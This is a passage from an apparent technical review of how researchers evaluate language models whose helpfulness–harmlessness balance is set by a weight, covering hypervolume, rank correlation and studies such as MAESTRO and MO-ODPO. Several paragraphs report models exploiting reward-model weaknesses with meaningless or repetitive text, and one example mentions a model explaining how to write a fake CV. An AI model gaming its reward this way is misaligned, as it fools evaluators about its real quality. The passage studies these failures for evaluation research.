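| Summary | Better if | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
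| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | higher | 11 | 10 |
| Average weighted return | higher | 3.47 | 3.73 |
| Worst weighted return | higher | 3 | 2 |
| Gap | lower | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Maximum spread | higher | 3 | 4 |
| Sparsity | lower | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inverted generational distance | lower | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Which method is better depends on who will use the model. If most people want a balanced assistant, A is the better choice. Zhong and colleagues imagine a model that serves both children, who need very safe answers, and chemists, who already understand the hazards and mainly want help. B might suit a model that has to serve both groups better.

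### Moving the reference point

Method A has the larger hypervolume, 11 to 10, when the reference point is (0, 0), but method B has the larger one, 21 to 20, when the reference point is (−1, −1). Moving the reference point away from the curve adds a strip along each side of the covered area, and the strips are longer for a method that reaches further along each axis.

*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example of the same reversal and suggests a distant reference point for people who prefer extreme solutions. Even a small change can reverse a ranking. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), where lower objective values are better, moving the reference point from (11, 9) to (10, 11) changes the result from a 44–40 lead to a 48–49 deficit. For an assistant with adjustable weights, the extremes are likely to be a model that refuses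 very readily and one that complies very readily. With a distant reference point, a method scores extra for reaching them.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score that any method got on each objective at any weight, then subtracting 10% of the range. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) defends a very similar rule, arguing that it counts every non-dominated point and keeps the reference point fairly close to the curves. With only A and B in the comparison, the rule puts the reference point at (0.6, 0.6), and A wins by 6.56 to 4.36. Adding a poor third method that scores (−1, −1) at every weight moves the reference point to (−1.6, −1.6), and B then wins by 28.56 to 26.36, although neither A nor B has changed.

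The opposite problem arises when the reference point is too close. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that a solution outside the region the reference point defines adds nothing to the hypervolume. Tan and colleagues use the worst observed score on each objective as the reference point, without a margin, so the least helpful point adds no area, however harmless it is.

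*APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, goes further and uses the untuned model as the reference point. One model tuned only to render text improved its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but it fell from 4.07 to 4.06 on a measure of image quality and from 5.39 to 5.32 on aesthetics, so its hypervolume was zero. If methods A and B had both started from a model at (2, 2), only A's point at (3, 3) would count. This rule might suit a developer who won't accept a loss on any objective. It would be a poor way to study models trained mainly for helpfulness or harmlessness, because they will usually score below the starting model on the other objective.

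### Changing the scale of one objective

If the harmlessness scores were five times as large, the factor by which the reward models of Zhong and colleagues differed from a public one, method B would overtake method A. A's worst weighted return would rise from 3 to 4.1, but B's would rise from 2 to 5. The order changes because both methods' worst result moves from equal weights to a helpfulness weight of 0.9, where the harmlessness scores count least and B does better.

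The ranking by average weighted return can change as well. A method that scores 1 point higher than A on helpfulness and 0.8 points lower on harmlessness at every weight would beat A by 0.1 on the original scale but lose by 1.5 on the new one. Rescaling both objectives to run from 0 to 1 would make them more comparable, but the scale would then depend on the highest and lowest scores in the comparison, so adding another method could change it.

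*The Hypervolume Indicator* notes that rescaling an objective doesn't change how hypervolume ranks sets of points. For example, multiplying every harmlessness score by five, including the reference point's, multiplies every hypervolume by five.

Hypervolumes can't be compared between papers. Zhong and colleagues report values from 0.01 to 17,097, depending on the task and on whether they measured rewards, accuracy or prediction error on test data. For helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, their method Panacea reached 840 with a Llama 2 model. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea on Llama 2 with different reward models and got 7.7.

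### When the summaries disagree

Lee and colleagues report these results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that blends models trained on mixtures of the objectives, rather than models each trained on a single objective. The last column adds the gap to the worst weighted return to give each method's return at its best weight.

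| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted return | Worst weighted return | Gap | Best weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 |

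MAESTRO comes first on all four summaries in the paper, but Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups and Rewards-in-Context all beat it in the last column, which shows each method's result at its best weight. For the two blending methods, that weight may well be at one end of the grid, where the blend contains mostly or only one model. A developer who needs only that setting might be better off with one of these methods. The table leaves out the models trained separately for each weight, which the researchers compare with MAESTRO only on plots.

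Panacea's gap is almost as small as MAESTRO's, although its hypervolume is much lower. Its gap is smaller than that of Rewarded Soups almost entirely because its score at its best weight is lower (1.560 against 2.325). The two methods score about the same at their worst weights (0.315 and 0.293).

The rankings by average weighted return and by hypervolume differ even more for summaries, where the objectives are quality and faithfulness to the source. Panacea has the highest average weighted return of the five methods, 0.670, but the lowest hypervolume, 0.790. MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, 1.478, but Bone Soups has 1.470, and that difference is far smaller than the variation between MAESTRO's training runs.

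### What a small gap can mean

Lee and colleagues warn that the gap can be small because a model ignores the weight. A model that scores (3, 3) at every weight always has a weighted return of 3, so its gap is 0. Another model might score (3.2, 1.2), (3, 3) and (1.2, 3.2) at helpfulness weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its scores change with the weight, but its weighted return is also 3 each time. The two models therefore have the same average weighted return, worst weighted return and gap. Maximum spread distinguishes them, at 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

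A model that ignores the weight has a small gap only if it scores about equally on both objectives. For example, a model that always scored (4, 2) would have weighted returns of 3.8, 3 and 2.2 at the same weights, a gap of 1.6.

A large gap between weighted returns is not necessarily a fault. For the question about how burglars open locked doors, even the ideal solution has a weighted return of 1.88 when only one objective counts and 0.79 when the weights are equal. This gap of 1.09 exists because no response to that question scores as highly on both objectives as the best responses do on one. A method could close the gap by scoring worse when only one objective counts, but that would not be an improvement.

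Lee and colleagues therefore interpret the gap together with the worst weighted return and the curve itself. But a wide curve with high returns doesn't guarantee that each increase in a weight raises the matching score. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) tests this directly by measuring the rank correlation between weights and scores.

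## How can one tell whether the weight controls the model?

A trade-off curve can't show whether the weight controls a model, because a model that responds to the weights in reverse produces the same curve. The table compares method A, which scored (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) as the helpfulness weight fell, with a model that gets those scores in reverse order and one that scores (4, 4) at every weight. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the weights, from +1 for a perfect match to −1 for a perfect reversal.

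| Model | Hypervolume | Average weighted return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 11 | 3.47 | +1 |
| Method A in reverse | 11 | 1.87 | −1 |
| Always (4, 4) | 16 | 4 | undefined |

The model that ignores the weight beats method A on both hypervolume and average weighted return.

The (4, 4) model is still the better choice, since it scores at least as well as method A on both objectives at every setting, so controllability doesn't measure quality. Controllability matters when no model can score highly on everything, as with the question about burglars and locked doors, and users have to decide what to give up.

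Some researchers calculate returns in a way that does not detect even the reversal. For each weight, they take the best point anywhere on the curve rather than the point that weight produced. Method A in reverse would therefore get 3.47, the same as the original. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* warns that this measure, called expected utility, assumes the model always picks the right behaviour for the weight.

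### Rank correlation for each objective

The same paper defines controllability as how far changes in the weights produce the intended changes in behaviour. Its formula doesn't specify how to measure the match between weights and scores. The paper proposes rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective because a combined figure can hide an objective that doesn't respond to its weight.

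There are two common versions. Spearman's correlation replaces the weights and scores with their ranks and calculates the ordinary correlation between them. Without ties, this comes to

1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of settings. Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of settings:

(pairs where the higher weight has the higher score − pairs where it has the lower score) ÷ all pairs

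Suppose a model scores 1.0, 1.8, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.0 for harmlessness at harmlessness weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8. If the scores instead rise up to a weight of 0.7 and then fall at 0.9 to the lowest of the five, Spearman's correlation is 0 and Kendall's is 0.2. Spearman's is lower because it squares the rank differences, and the last score is four places from where it should be.

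The researchers recommend Kendall's version if the score only has to rise with the weight, and Spearman's if it should also rise roughly in proportion. But Spearman's seems unsuited to testing proportionality, since both versions ignore the size of the changes. A model that scored 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 would get a perfect +1 on either, although no user would notice the difference. Evaluators should therefore report how much the scores change as well as their order.

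Small movements may also be noise. If individual response scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, close to what Tan and colleagues found for helpfulness, an average over 1,000 prompts will typically be off by about 0.06. Even if the weight has no effect on the model, the averages will differ slightly between settings, and a rank correlation will order them however small the differences are. A perfect +1 will occur by chance one time in six with three settings and one time in 720 with six.

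### An experiment with game-playing agents

The controllability paper tests its measure on agents that play simplified versions of three video games. None of the agents is a language model. In Tetris, the agents earn separate rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, they earn rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes, and lose points for crashing. The third game is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which teams try to destroy each other's base. Agents earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and receive a penalty for dying.

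For each game, the researchers trained a steerable agent, which received the weights as an input, and two kinds of blind agent, which did not. One blind agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other used the same multi-objective version of PPO as the steerable agent. The researchers trained 30 copies of each kind, selected the best, and ran the steerable agent at 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights.

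| Game | Hypervolume: PPO, blind | Hypervolume: multi-objective PPO, blind | Hypervolume: steerable agent | Spearman's correlations for the steerable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | survival 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.160, remains −0.655, survival 0.959 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | lines 0.874, dropping 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

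In MOBA, the blind PPO agent had more than three times the hypervolume of the steerable agent. The PPO agent may simply have played better, so the other blind agent is a closer match for the steerable one. The hypervolumes of those two are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.37, even though the weights can influence only the steerable agent. The steerable agent had the largest hypervolume only in Tetris.

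Separate correlations also reveal differences between objectives that a single figure would hide. In MOBA, changing the weight on experience had a clear effect, while changing the weight on towers had almost none. But a correlation below 1 isn't always a fault. With three objectives, a weight of 0.4 on one leaves 0.6 to divide between the other two, and different divisions can produce different scores at the same weight.

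The oddest result is in Snake, where the agent collected less reward from eating other snakes' remains as the weight on that reward rose. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design. A plausible explanation is that a snake must stay alive to eat, and a higher weight on remains leaves less weight for avoiding crashes. The rewards also differ greatly in size, with 0.01 for eating remains and −1 for crashing.

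Something similar could happen in a language model, even with perfect training. Suppose someone asks for help comforting a friend, and the starting model is equally likely to give a kind answer or an insulting one. The kind answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and the insulting answer scores 0 on both. If β is 1, the ideal solution gives the kind answer 94% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.1, but only 77% of the time at a weight of 0.9. Average helpfulness falls because the weight moves from harmlessness, where the two answers differ by 3 points, to helpfulness, where they differ by 1. A negative correlation between helpfulness and its weight can therefore come from the reward scales rather than from a model that responds incorrectly to the weight.

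The criticism of hypervolume carries over most securely from the games to language models, because it follows from the formula and holds for any model. The correlations from the games are weak evidence of how well language models respond to weights. The games also count crashes and cleared lines exactly, whereas a reward model only estimates helpfulness or harmlessness.

The researchers' informal test in Tetris suggests another useful design. Halfway through a 1,000-step game, they switched all the weight from clearing lines and dropping pieces to rotating pieces. After a short delay, the same agent rotated pieces much more often. This was only one game, but an evaluator could run a similar test on a language model by keeping the prompt and random seed fixed and changing only the weight.

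### Matching the proportions of the weights

An evaluator can also check whether the scores are in the same proportions as the weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly. Method A averages 0.99 over its three settings, and its reversed version averages 0.57. But a model can score high on this measure while ignoring the weights. The model that always scores (4, 4) gets 0.85, and in the game experiment, the blind PPO agent had the same cosine similarity in Snake as the steerable agent, 0.783.

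For language models, adding 10 to every score from a reward model doesn't change how the responses compare, but it lowers method A's cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.90. The model that ignores the weight stays at 0.85, so the two are now only 0.05 apart. Rank correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every score or when the scale is stretched.

Evaluators can also check compliance prompt by prompt, by generating responses to each prompt at harmlessness weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and counting how often the higher weight gives the higher harmlessness score. This count helps explain a change in average harmlessness. A rise of 0.4 may mean that every response became slightly safer, or that one in ten gained 4 points while the others stayed the same. The second pattern could be right if only one prompt in ten involves a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it would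 disappoint a user who expected a gradual change in tone.

### Separating the requested change from side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure both how much a model changes what the user asked it to change and how much it changes everything else. The model's task is to rewrite text, not to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They use fixed formulas to score each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescale each score to run from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the scores the user wanted and those of the rewritten text.

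Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same. The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.41, and it has two parts:

- miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25
- side effects = movement at right angles to the requested direction ÷ total movement = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

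The model got most of the way to the requested difficulty, but it mainly did something nobody had asked for.

Chang and colleagues gave models 64 texts with 32 goals for each. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the attributes at random. Its median for side effects was 0.718. Larger Llama models were better calibrated, but their side effects were only slightly smaller. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.535 for changes that usually don't go together, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 for changes that usually do.

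An evaluation needs to measure both miscalibration and side effects, because a model can easily do well on one alone. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases. A copy has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1 because it makes none of the requested change. When the researchers trained the model only to avoid side effects, its side effects fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Training on the full steering error cut miscalibration to 0.294 and left side effects about the same, at 0.160.

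This approach is harder to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness, because a weight of 0.8 doesn't specify which scores the model should reach. An evaluator could use the scores of a model trained separately at that weight as the target, but the measured error would then include any faults in that model. When harmlessness is given more weight, some loss of helpfulness may be part of the trade-off the user requested rather than a side effect. Changes in qualities outside the trade-off, such as length or politeness, are easier to count as side effects.

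### What to compare the model with

These measures mean little without a comparison. The most basic comparison is with a model that cannot respond to the weight. The researchers train it on the same data and mixture of weights as the steerable model, but leave the weight out of its input. Any variation in its scores across settings is noise, so a steerable model's scores must vary clearly more. Because the game experiment included such agents, the researchers could tell that a cosine similarity of 0.783 was not evidence of control.

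Shuffling the weights takes less computation because it needs no further training. The evaluator keeps the measured scores, assigns them to the weights at random and recalculates the summary. There are six ways to match Method A's three points to its three weights, and the weighted return averages 2.67 across them. The actual value of 3.47 is 0.8 higher, and this gain comes from producing the right point at the right weight. For the model that always scores (4, 4), every order gives 4, so the gain is 0. Three weights are too few for a statistical test, but with eleven an evaluator could draw thousands of random orders.

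When a method writes the weight into the prompt, the evaluator should also test the model as it was before the training under test, using the same prompts and weights. A model that already follows instructions may react to "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" because it understands the words, so a high rank correlation after training doesn't show that the training produced it. The evaluator should therefore measure how much the correlation and the range of scores improve with training. Chang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for rewriting and found that training lowered the mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Keeping the best of 128 versions generated by the original model gave an error of 0.210, so that model could already produce better-steered text but rarely did so on a single attempt.

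### A weight the model never receives

In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a method called λ-DPO and state that users can adjust the weights, written λ (lambda), without retraining. Their experiments don't test this claim, and the method as they describe it gives a trained model no way to receive the weights.

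The training data contain several responses to each prompt, with separate judgements for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and fluency. For each quality, these judgements become target shares, so that the better responses get larger shares. At each training step, the researchers draw random weights, average the target shares in those proportions, and adjust the model towards the result. The quantity they minimise is

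− sum over the responses of (weighted target share × log of the model's share)

The model's share for a response depends on how much more likely the tuned model is than the starting model to give that response, relative to the other responses. This share depends on the prompt and the responses, but not on λ.

Suppose the helpfulness target gives the first of two responses a share of 90%, and the honesty target gives it 30%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the combined target is 78%, and with a weight of 0.2 it is 42%. The prompt is the same in both cases, so nothing in the model's input indicates which target applies. Because the formula is linear in the target shares, averaging it over random weights gives the same result as using the average target, which is 60% if all weights are equally likely. The random weights make individual training steps vary, but on average they train the model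 towards one fixed mixture.

Sun and colleagues also try drawing some weights more often than others, based on predicted test results. This changes the mixture but doesn't make it adjustable. If training used the ten combinations they list, the average weights would be about 0.20 for helpfulness, 0.23 for honesty, 0.32 for instruction-following and 0.25 for fluency.

A user could control the model through λ only if the model received it, for example as text in the prompt, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, or through the network's parameters, as in Panacea. The training steps that Sun and colleagues describe include neither. In the code printed in an earlier version of the paper, the model receives only the prompt and response tokens and a mask marking which tokens to read. The target shares are used to calculate the loss.

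In the experiment that comes closest to testing the weights, the researchers trained a separate model for each of four qualities, with all the weight on that quality. The models differed very little. Their averages on six standard tests, including MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (school science) and MathQA (mathematics problems), ranged from 45.53% to 45.78%, and a model trained with equal weights got 46.23%. The order of the four is probably not meaningful, because instruction-following had the lowest average in the earlier version of the paper, which used a partly different set of tests, and the highest in the later version. Even a large difference between these models would not have shown that a user can steer a single model.

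These tests also don't measure the qualities being weighted. None measures helpfulness, and harmlessness is not one of the four qualities. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests for common falsehoods, comes closest to measuring honesty. The model trained only for honesty scored 27.91% on it and the model trained only for helpfulness scored 28.03%, a difference of about one question.

λ-DPO may still be a good training method. With Llama 3.2, at 1 billion parameters, it averaged 46.23% on the six tests, compared with 43.69% for ordinary DPO. The improvement could come from learning from several responses at once instead of pairs, which doesn't require a controllable weight. To test for control, the researchers would first have to give the model λ as an input, then vary it on the same prompts and score the responses for each quality.

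## What evidence shows that changing the weight changes behaviour?

Several research groups have scored a model's responses to the same prompts at a range of weights, which is the kind of test λ-DPO lacks. Some use the weight to blend the parameters of specialist models, and others write it into the prompt. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applies it while the model is writing, with no training.

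| Study | Where the weight acts | Model | Prompts | Weights | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | Blend of parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | News and Reddit posts | 0 to 1 | Completeness and accuracy of summaries |
| Gupta and colleagues | Prompt | PaLM 2 XS and XXS | Anthropic's | 11 | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| He and colleagues | Prompt | Llama 2 | Anthropic's | 11 | Helpfulness with harmlessness or humour |
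| Lee and colleagues | Prompt | Llama 2, 7 billion | BeaverTails and Anthropic's | 11 | Helpfulness with harmlessness or humour |
| Luo and colleagues | Choice of each token | Qwen3, 8 billion (for the trained methods) | Anthropic's | 6 | Helpfulness and humour |
| Jiang and colleagues | One training run per weight | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Reddit posts | 6 | Quality and faithfulness of summaries |

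All six studies mainly score behaviour with reward models that were also used to train at least some of the models compared. The results therefore show changes in behaviour as measured by those reward models.

### Blending specialists

The earliest of these experiments, by Rame and colleagues, blended a summariser trained for completeness with one trained for factual accuracy. The blends scored above the straight line between the two original models, and their curve was similar in shape to that of models trained separately for each weight. The researchers measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. Blending therefore lost little compared with separate training on these tasks. The researchers also tested an assistant,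 but every reward model in that test scored whether an answer was adequate, so the test didn't measure harmlessness.

Gupta and colleagues used DPO to train one specialist model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then blended them at eleven weights. The blends' scores covered a very wide range, and each specialist had the highest score of any method on its own objective. At intermediate weights, the blends balanced the two objectives less well than a single model trained on many weights. *PEO* (2025) also found that blends could move flexibly between helpfulness and harmlessness, though each blend scored below a specialist on at least one of the two.

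Blending worked poorly when Jiang and colleagues tried it on summaries with a much smaller model. They measured the distances between neighbouring points on the curve as the weight rose from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.2. The longest distance was about 161 times the shortest. The variation they report among the five distances implies that one of them made up at least about two-thirds of the curve's length. A user raising the weight from 0 to 1 would see little change, then a large change, then little change again.

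The researchers suggest that the small model and limited training may have caused the result. The task alone can't explain it, because Rame and colleagues' blends worked on Reddit summaries with very similar scorers and a model 14 times as large.

Bone Soups, which blends models trained on mixtures of the objectives, can also fail. An extra setting controls how much each model's training favours its main objective. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 in their main comparison, but the curve collapsed at some other values, especially at 0.6, the value recommended in the original Bone Soups paper.

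A plausible reason is that at 0.6 the two models train on nearly the same mixture, so the blend has to amplify a small difference. Matching a helpfulness weight of 1 would mean multiplying the more helpful model's parameter values by 3 and subtracting twice the other model's (3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1). At 0.7, the multiples are only 1.75 and 0.75. Lee and colleagues also left out a step called extrapolation, because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set, so the complete method might do better at 0.6.

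### Writing the weight in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues tested their method, MO-ODPO, on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. With both sizes, the eleven settings produced a well-spread curve, and the researchers describe its points as evenly spaced.

Because a model can learn to exploit its reward models, the researchers also asked another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to judge 1,000 responses. It compared MO-ODPO with each rival method at helpfulness weights of 0.8 and 0.2. To reduce order bias, the researchers counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its rivals'. This is useful evidence about quality, but it doesn't test the effect of the weight directly, because each comparison was between different methods at the same weight. For a direct test, the judge would have to compare one model's responses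 at 0.8 with its responses at 0.2.

One example compares responses at two weights, though only for a single prompt, in which a user wants to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With helpfulness weighted at 0.8, the MO-ODPO model advised against the plan and listed its risks. At 0.2, it declined to help and briefly mentioned fines and prison. A rival model, trained by reinforcement learning with the weights in its prompt, explained how to write a fake CV at 0.8 and gave only a refusal at 0.2. The rival's behaviour changed more, but many developers would prefer the MO-ODPO model's response at both weights.

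Multi-Objective Control, a method from He and colleagues, trains one model both to raise the weighted return and to bring its average scores close to the weights. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, training penalises average scores far from 0.8 and 0.2. The researchers used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the scores matched the weights.

| Method | Weights tested | Correlation, harmlessness and helpfulness | Correlation, humour and helpfulness | Average distance between points, harmlessness and helpfulness |
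|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.600 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.363 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.015 |
| Separate training runs | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.110 |

These correlations are high for every method. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so the 0.96 for Rewarded Soups means only one pair was in the wrong order. The perfect score for separate training runs is weaker evidence than the one for Multi-Objective Control, because five settings fall into the right order by chance one time in 120, compared with about one in 40 million for eleven settings. The methods differ more in how far their points spread than in these correlations.

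However, the correlation combines the two objectives. The researchers calculated the angle of each point from a fixed reference point and compared the order of the angles with the order of the weights. If helpfulness rose steadily while harmlessness stayed at 3, the angle would still change in order and the correlation would be 1.00. A separate correlation for each objective would show whether this had happened.

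The model's scores also followed the weights when it was given four random sets that were not used in training, with no obvious loss of quality. This was a fairly easy test because the model had trained on every multiple of 0.1, so each new weight was within 0.05 of one it had trained on.

### A new pair of objectives

Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO, their single model, matched or beat the models trained separately for each weight. Its lead over the other methods was largest on BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts there weaken the weight instruction's effect on the response, and that MAESTRO's training keeps the instruction effective. This might explain its lead over Rewards-in-Context, but not over the blending methods, which don't put a weight in the prompt.

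They then tested whether the model had learned a general skill of balancing objectives. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instruction, asking for a balance of humour and helpfulness, and also did the reverse. For comparison, they gave the same instructions to the starting model, which had not been trained on weighted objectives. The starting model's responses barely changed, while the trained model's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. The trained model also reached most of the curve of a model trained on the new pair.

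Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learned to read a stated preference and act on it. That may be right, but helpfulness was in both the training pair and the test pair, so only one of the objectives was new. The humour scorer also favours short, casual replies over long explanations, so a model that had only learned to write less when helpfulness had a low weight could score well on the test pair too. A test on two objectives that were both absent from training would distinguish between these explanations.

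The starting model was also a version of Llama 2 with only basic fine-tuning, so its weak response to the instruction doesn't show how a model that follows instructions better would respond.

### Applying the weight while the model writes

Luo and colleagues compared trained and untrained methods on humour and helpfulness, changing the weight in steps of 0.2. The three trained methods (separate training runs, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding) produced smooth curves with well-spread points. Writing the weights in an ordinary prompt gave higher scores overall, but the points were poorly spread. OPAD, which strengthens the effect of the prompt as the model writes, also produced poorly spread points.

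A user may care more about high scores than well-spread points, as with the model that always scored (4, 4). The researchers attribute the trained methods' lower scores to differences between the training and test data. They also found that these methods were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving a meaningful answer.

Prompted models seem to have more trouble with numerical weights, such as "80%" and "20%", than with descriptions of what the user wants. In a separate test, the researchers tested models on four equally weighted preferences, such as a request for concise language, and asked GPT-4o to grade how well the responses met them. Adding the preferences to the prompt raised the average grade of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 3.66 to 4.19 out of 5.

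MATO, their own method, runs the model once for each objective's description at every token and combines the predictions according to the weights. On humour and helpfulness, it produced a much better curve than the other untrained methods. It also changes the weights as it writes, to help whichever objective is falling behind:

new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−score so far / τ)

The score so far measures how well the text already fits the objective. τ (tau), which the researchers set to 1, limits how far the weights can move. Suppose a user sets helpfulness at 0.8 and humour at 0.2, and the text so far scores 2 points higher for helpfulness. MATO then lowers the helpfulness weight to 0.35 for the next token, though this weight still depends partly on the user's setting.

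This experiment is only indirect evidence about safety, because none of the steering tests included harmlessness. Humour also conflicts with helpfulness less than harmlessness does.

### Why the objectives have to conflict

Changing the weight can change a response only if different responses are best at different weights. Lee and colleagues tested several pairs of objectives to see how often the two reward models agree on the order of responses. They also calculated Spearman's correlation between the scores.

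| Prompts | Objectives | Same order | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Anthropic's | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality (another scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

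If two scorers always agreed, the same response would be best at every weight, so changing the weight would have no effect. Changing it also has little effect when the scorers are unrelated and agree about half the time, because a summary can score highly on both objectives and be the best choice at almost any weight. At 26% agreement, responses that score well for helpfulness tend to score badly for harmlessness, so the model has to trade one against the other, and the weight can determine which it favours.

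The last pair of scorers in the table reduced MAESTRO's curve to a single point. But agreement alone doesn't determine how long a curve will be. The other pair for summaries has almost the same agreement, and Jiang and colleagues used it and got clearly separate points from models trained at different weights. The sizes of the scores and the strength of the drift penalty probably matter too, and a measure of agreement based on order ignores both.

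### Why MO-ODPO failed in a second test

When Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama 2 and tested it on BeaverTails, its scores at different weights stayed close together. They rescaled the rewards as the original paper does and tried several learning rates, drift penalties and ways of sampling the weights. Training for up to four passes through the data improved the scores slightly but didn't spread them out.

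They attribute the failure to the starting model, whose paired responses may have been too similar for the weight to change which one was preferred. They also trained only small adapters, whereas the original researchers trained all the parameters of a larger model, and for longer. They therefore treat the collapse as a result of their set-up, not as a flaw in the method.

The paper's measurements make the explanation less certain. On BeaverTails, the two reward models disagreed about which response was better in 74% of the pairs from the starting model. If both responses in each pair answered the same prompt, moving all the weight from one objective to the other would change the winner in most pairs, giving MO-ODPO plenty to learn from. The explanation is more plausible if many of the pairs combined responses to different prompts.

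Other differences could also be responsible. Gupta and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, which may have made it easier for the models to learn what the weights meant. Model size alone seems less likely to be the cause, since their method also worked on the smaller PaLM 2. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the two results show only that MO-ODPO works in some settings and not in others.

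Gupta and colleagues also reported collapses, which depended on how often they drew each weight during training. When they favoured extreme weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. When they favoured balanced weights for summaries, the results clustered near a single point. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fixed how often MAESTRO's training drew each weight. Favouring balanced weights was the best of three choices when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

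### Two barriers to smooth control

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR paper, describes two general causes of failure on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. The *optimisation gap* arises because training at different weights pushes the same parameters in conflicting directions, which fragments the model's behaviour across the weights. The *geometric gap* arises because a weighted sum can't select compromises where the Pareto front curves inward. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough.

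Both gaps could leave a model with very helpful and very harmless responses and little in between. Training a separate model for each weight can help tell the two gaps apart, because the models don't share parameters. If the separate models also miss the middle of the curve, the weighted sum is a likely cause. If they cover the middle and a single model doesn't, the single model's training is the more likely cause. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on BeaverTails, the separate models did spread out, so a dent in the front is an unlikely reason for MO-ODPO's collapse there.

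A weight can also change the scores by damaging the text. *ParetoHqD* (2025) gives examples of rival methods that repeated phrases or produced extremely short replies. One of these, Rewards-in-Context, produced confused, repetitive text, which got worse as the harmlessness weight increased. The paper's own method refused some malicious requests at a harmlessness weight of 1 but still offered related information, such as web links. These examples come from a paper promoting a competing method, so they don't establish how common the problem is. Evaluators should still read some responses at every setting, because nonsense may score well on harmlessness.

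### Evenly spaced weights and uneven results

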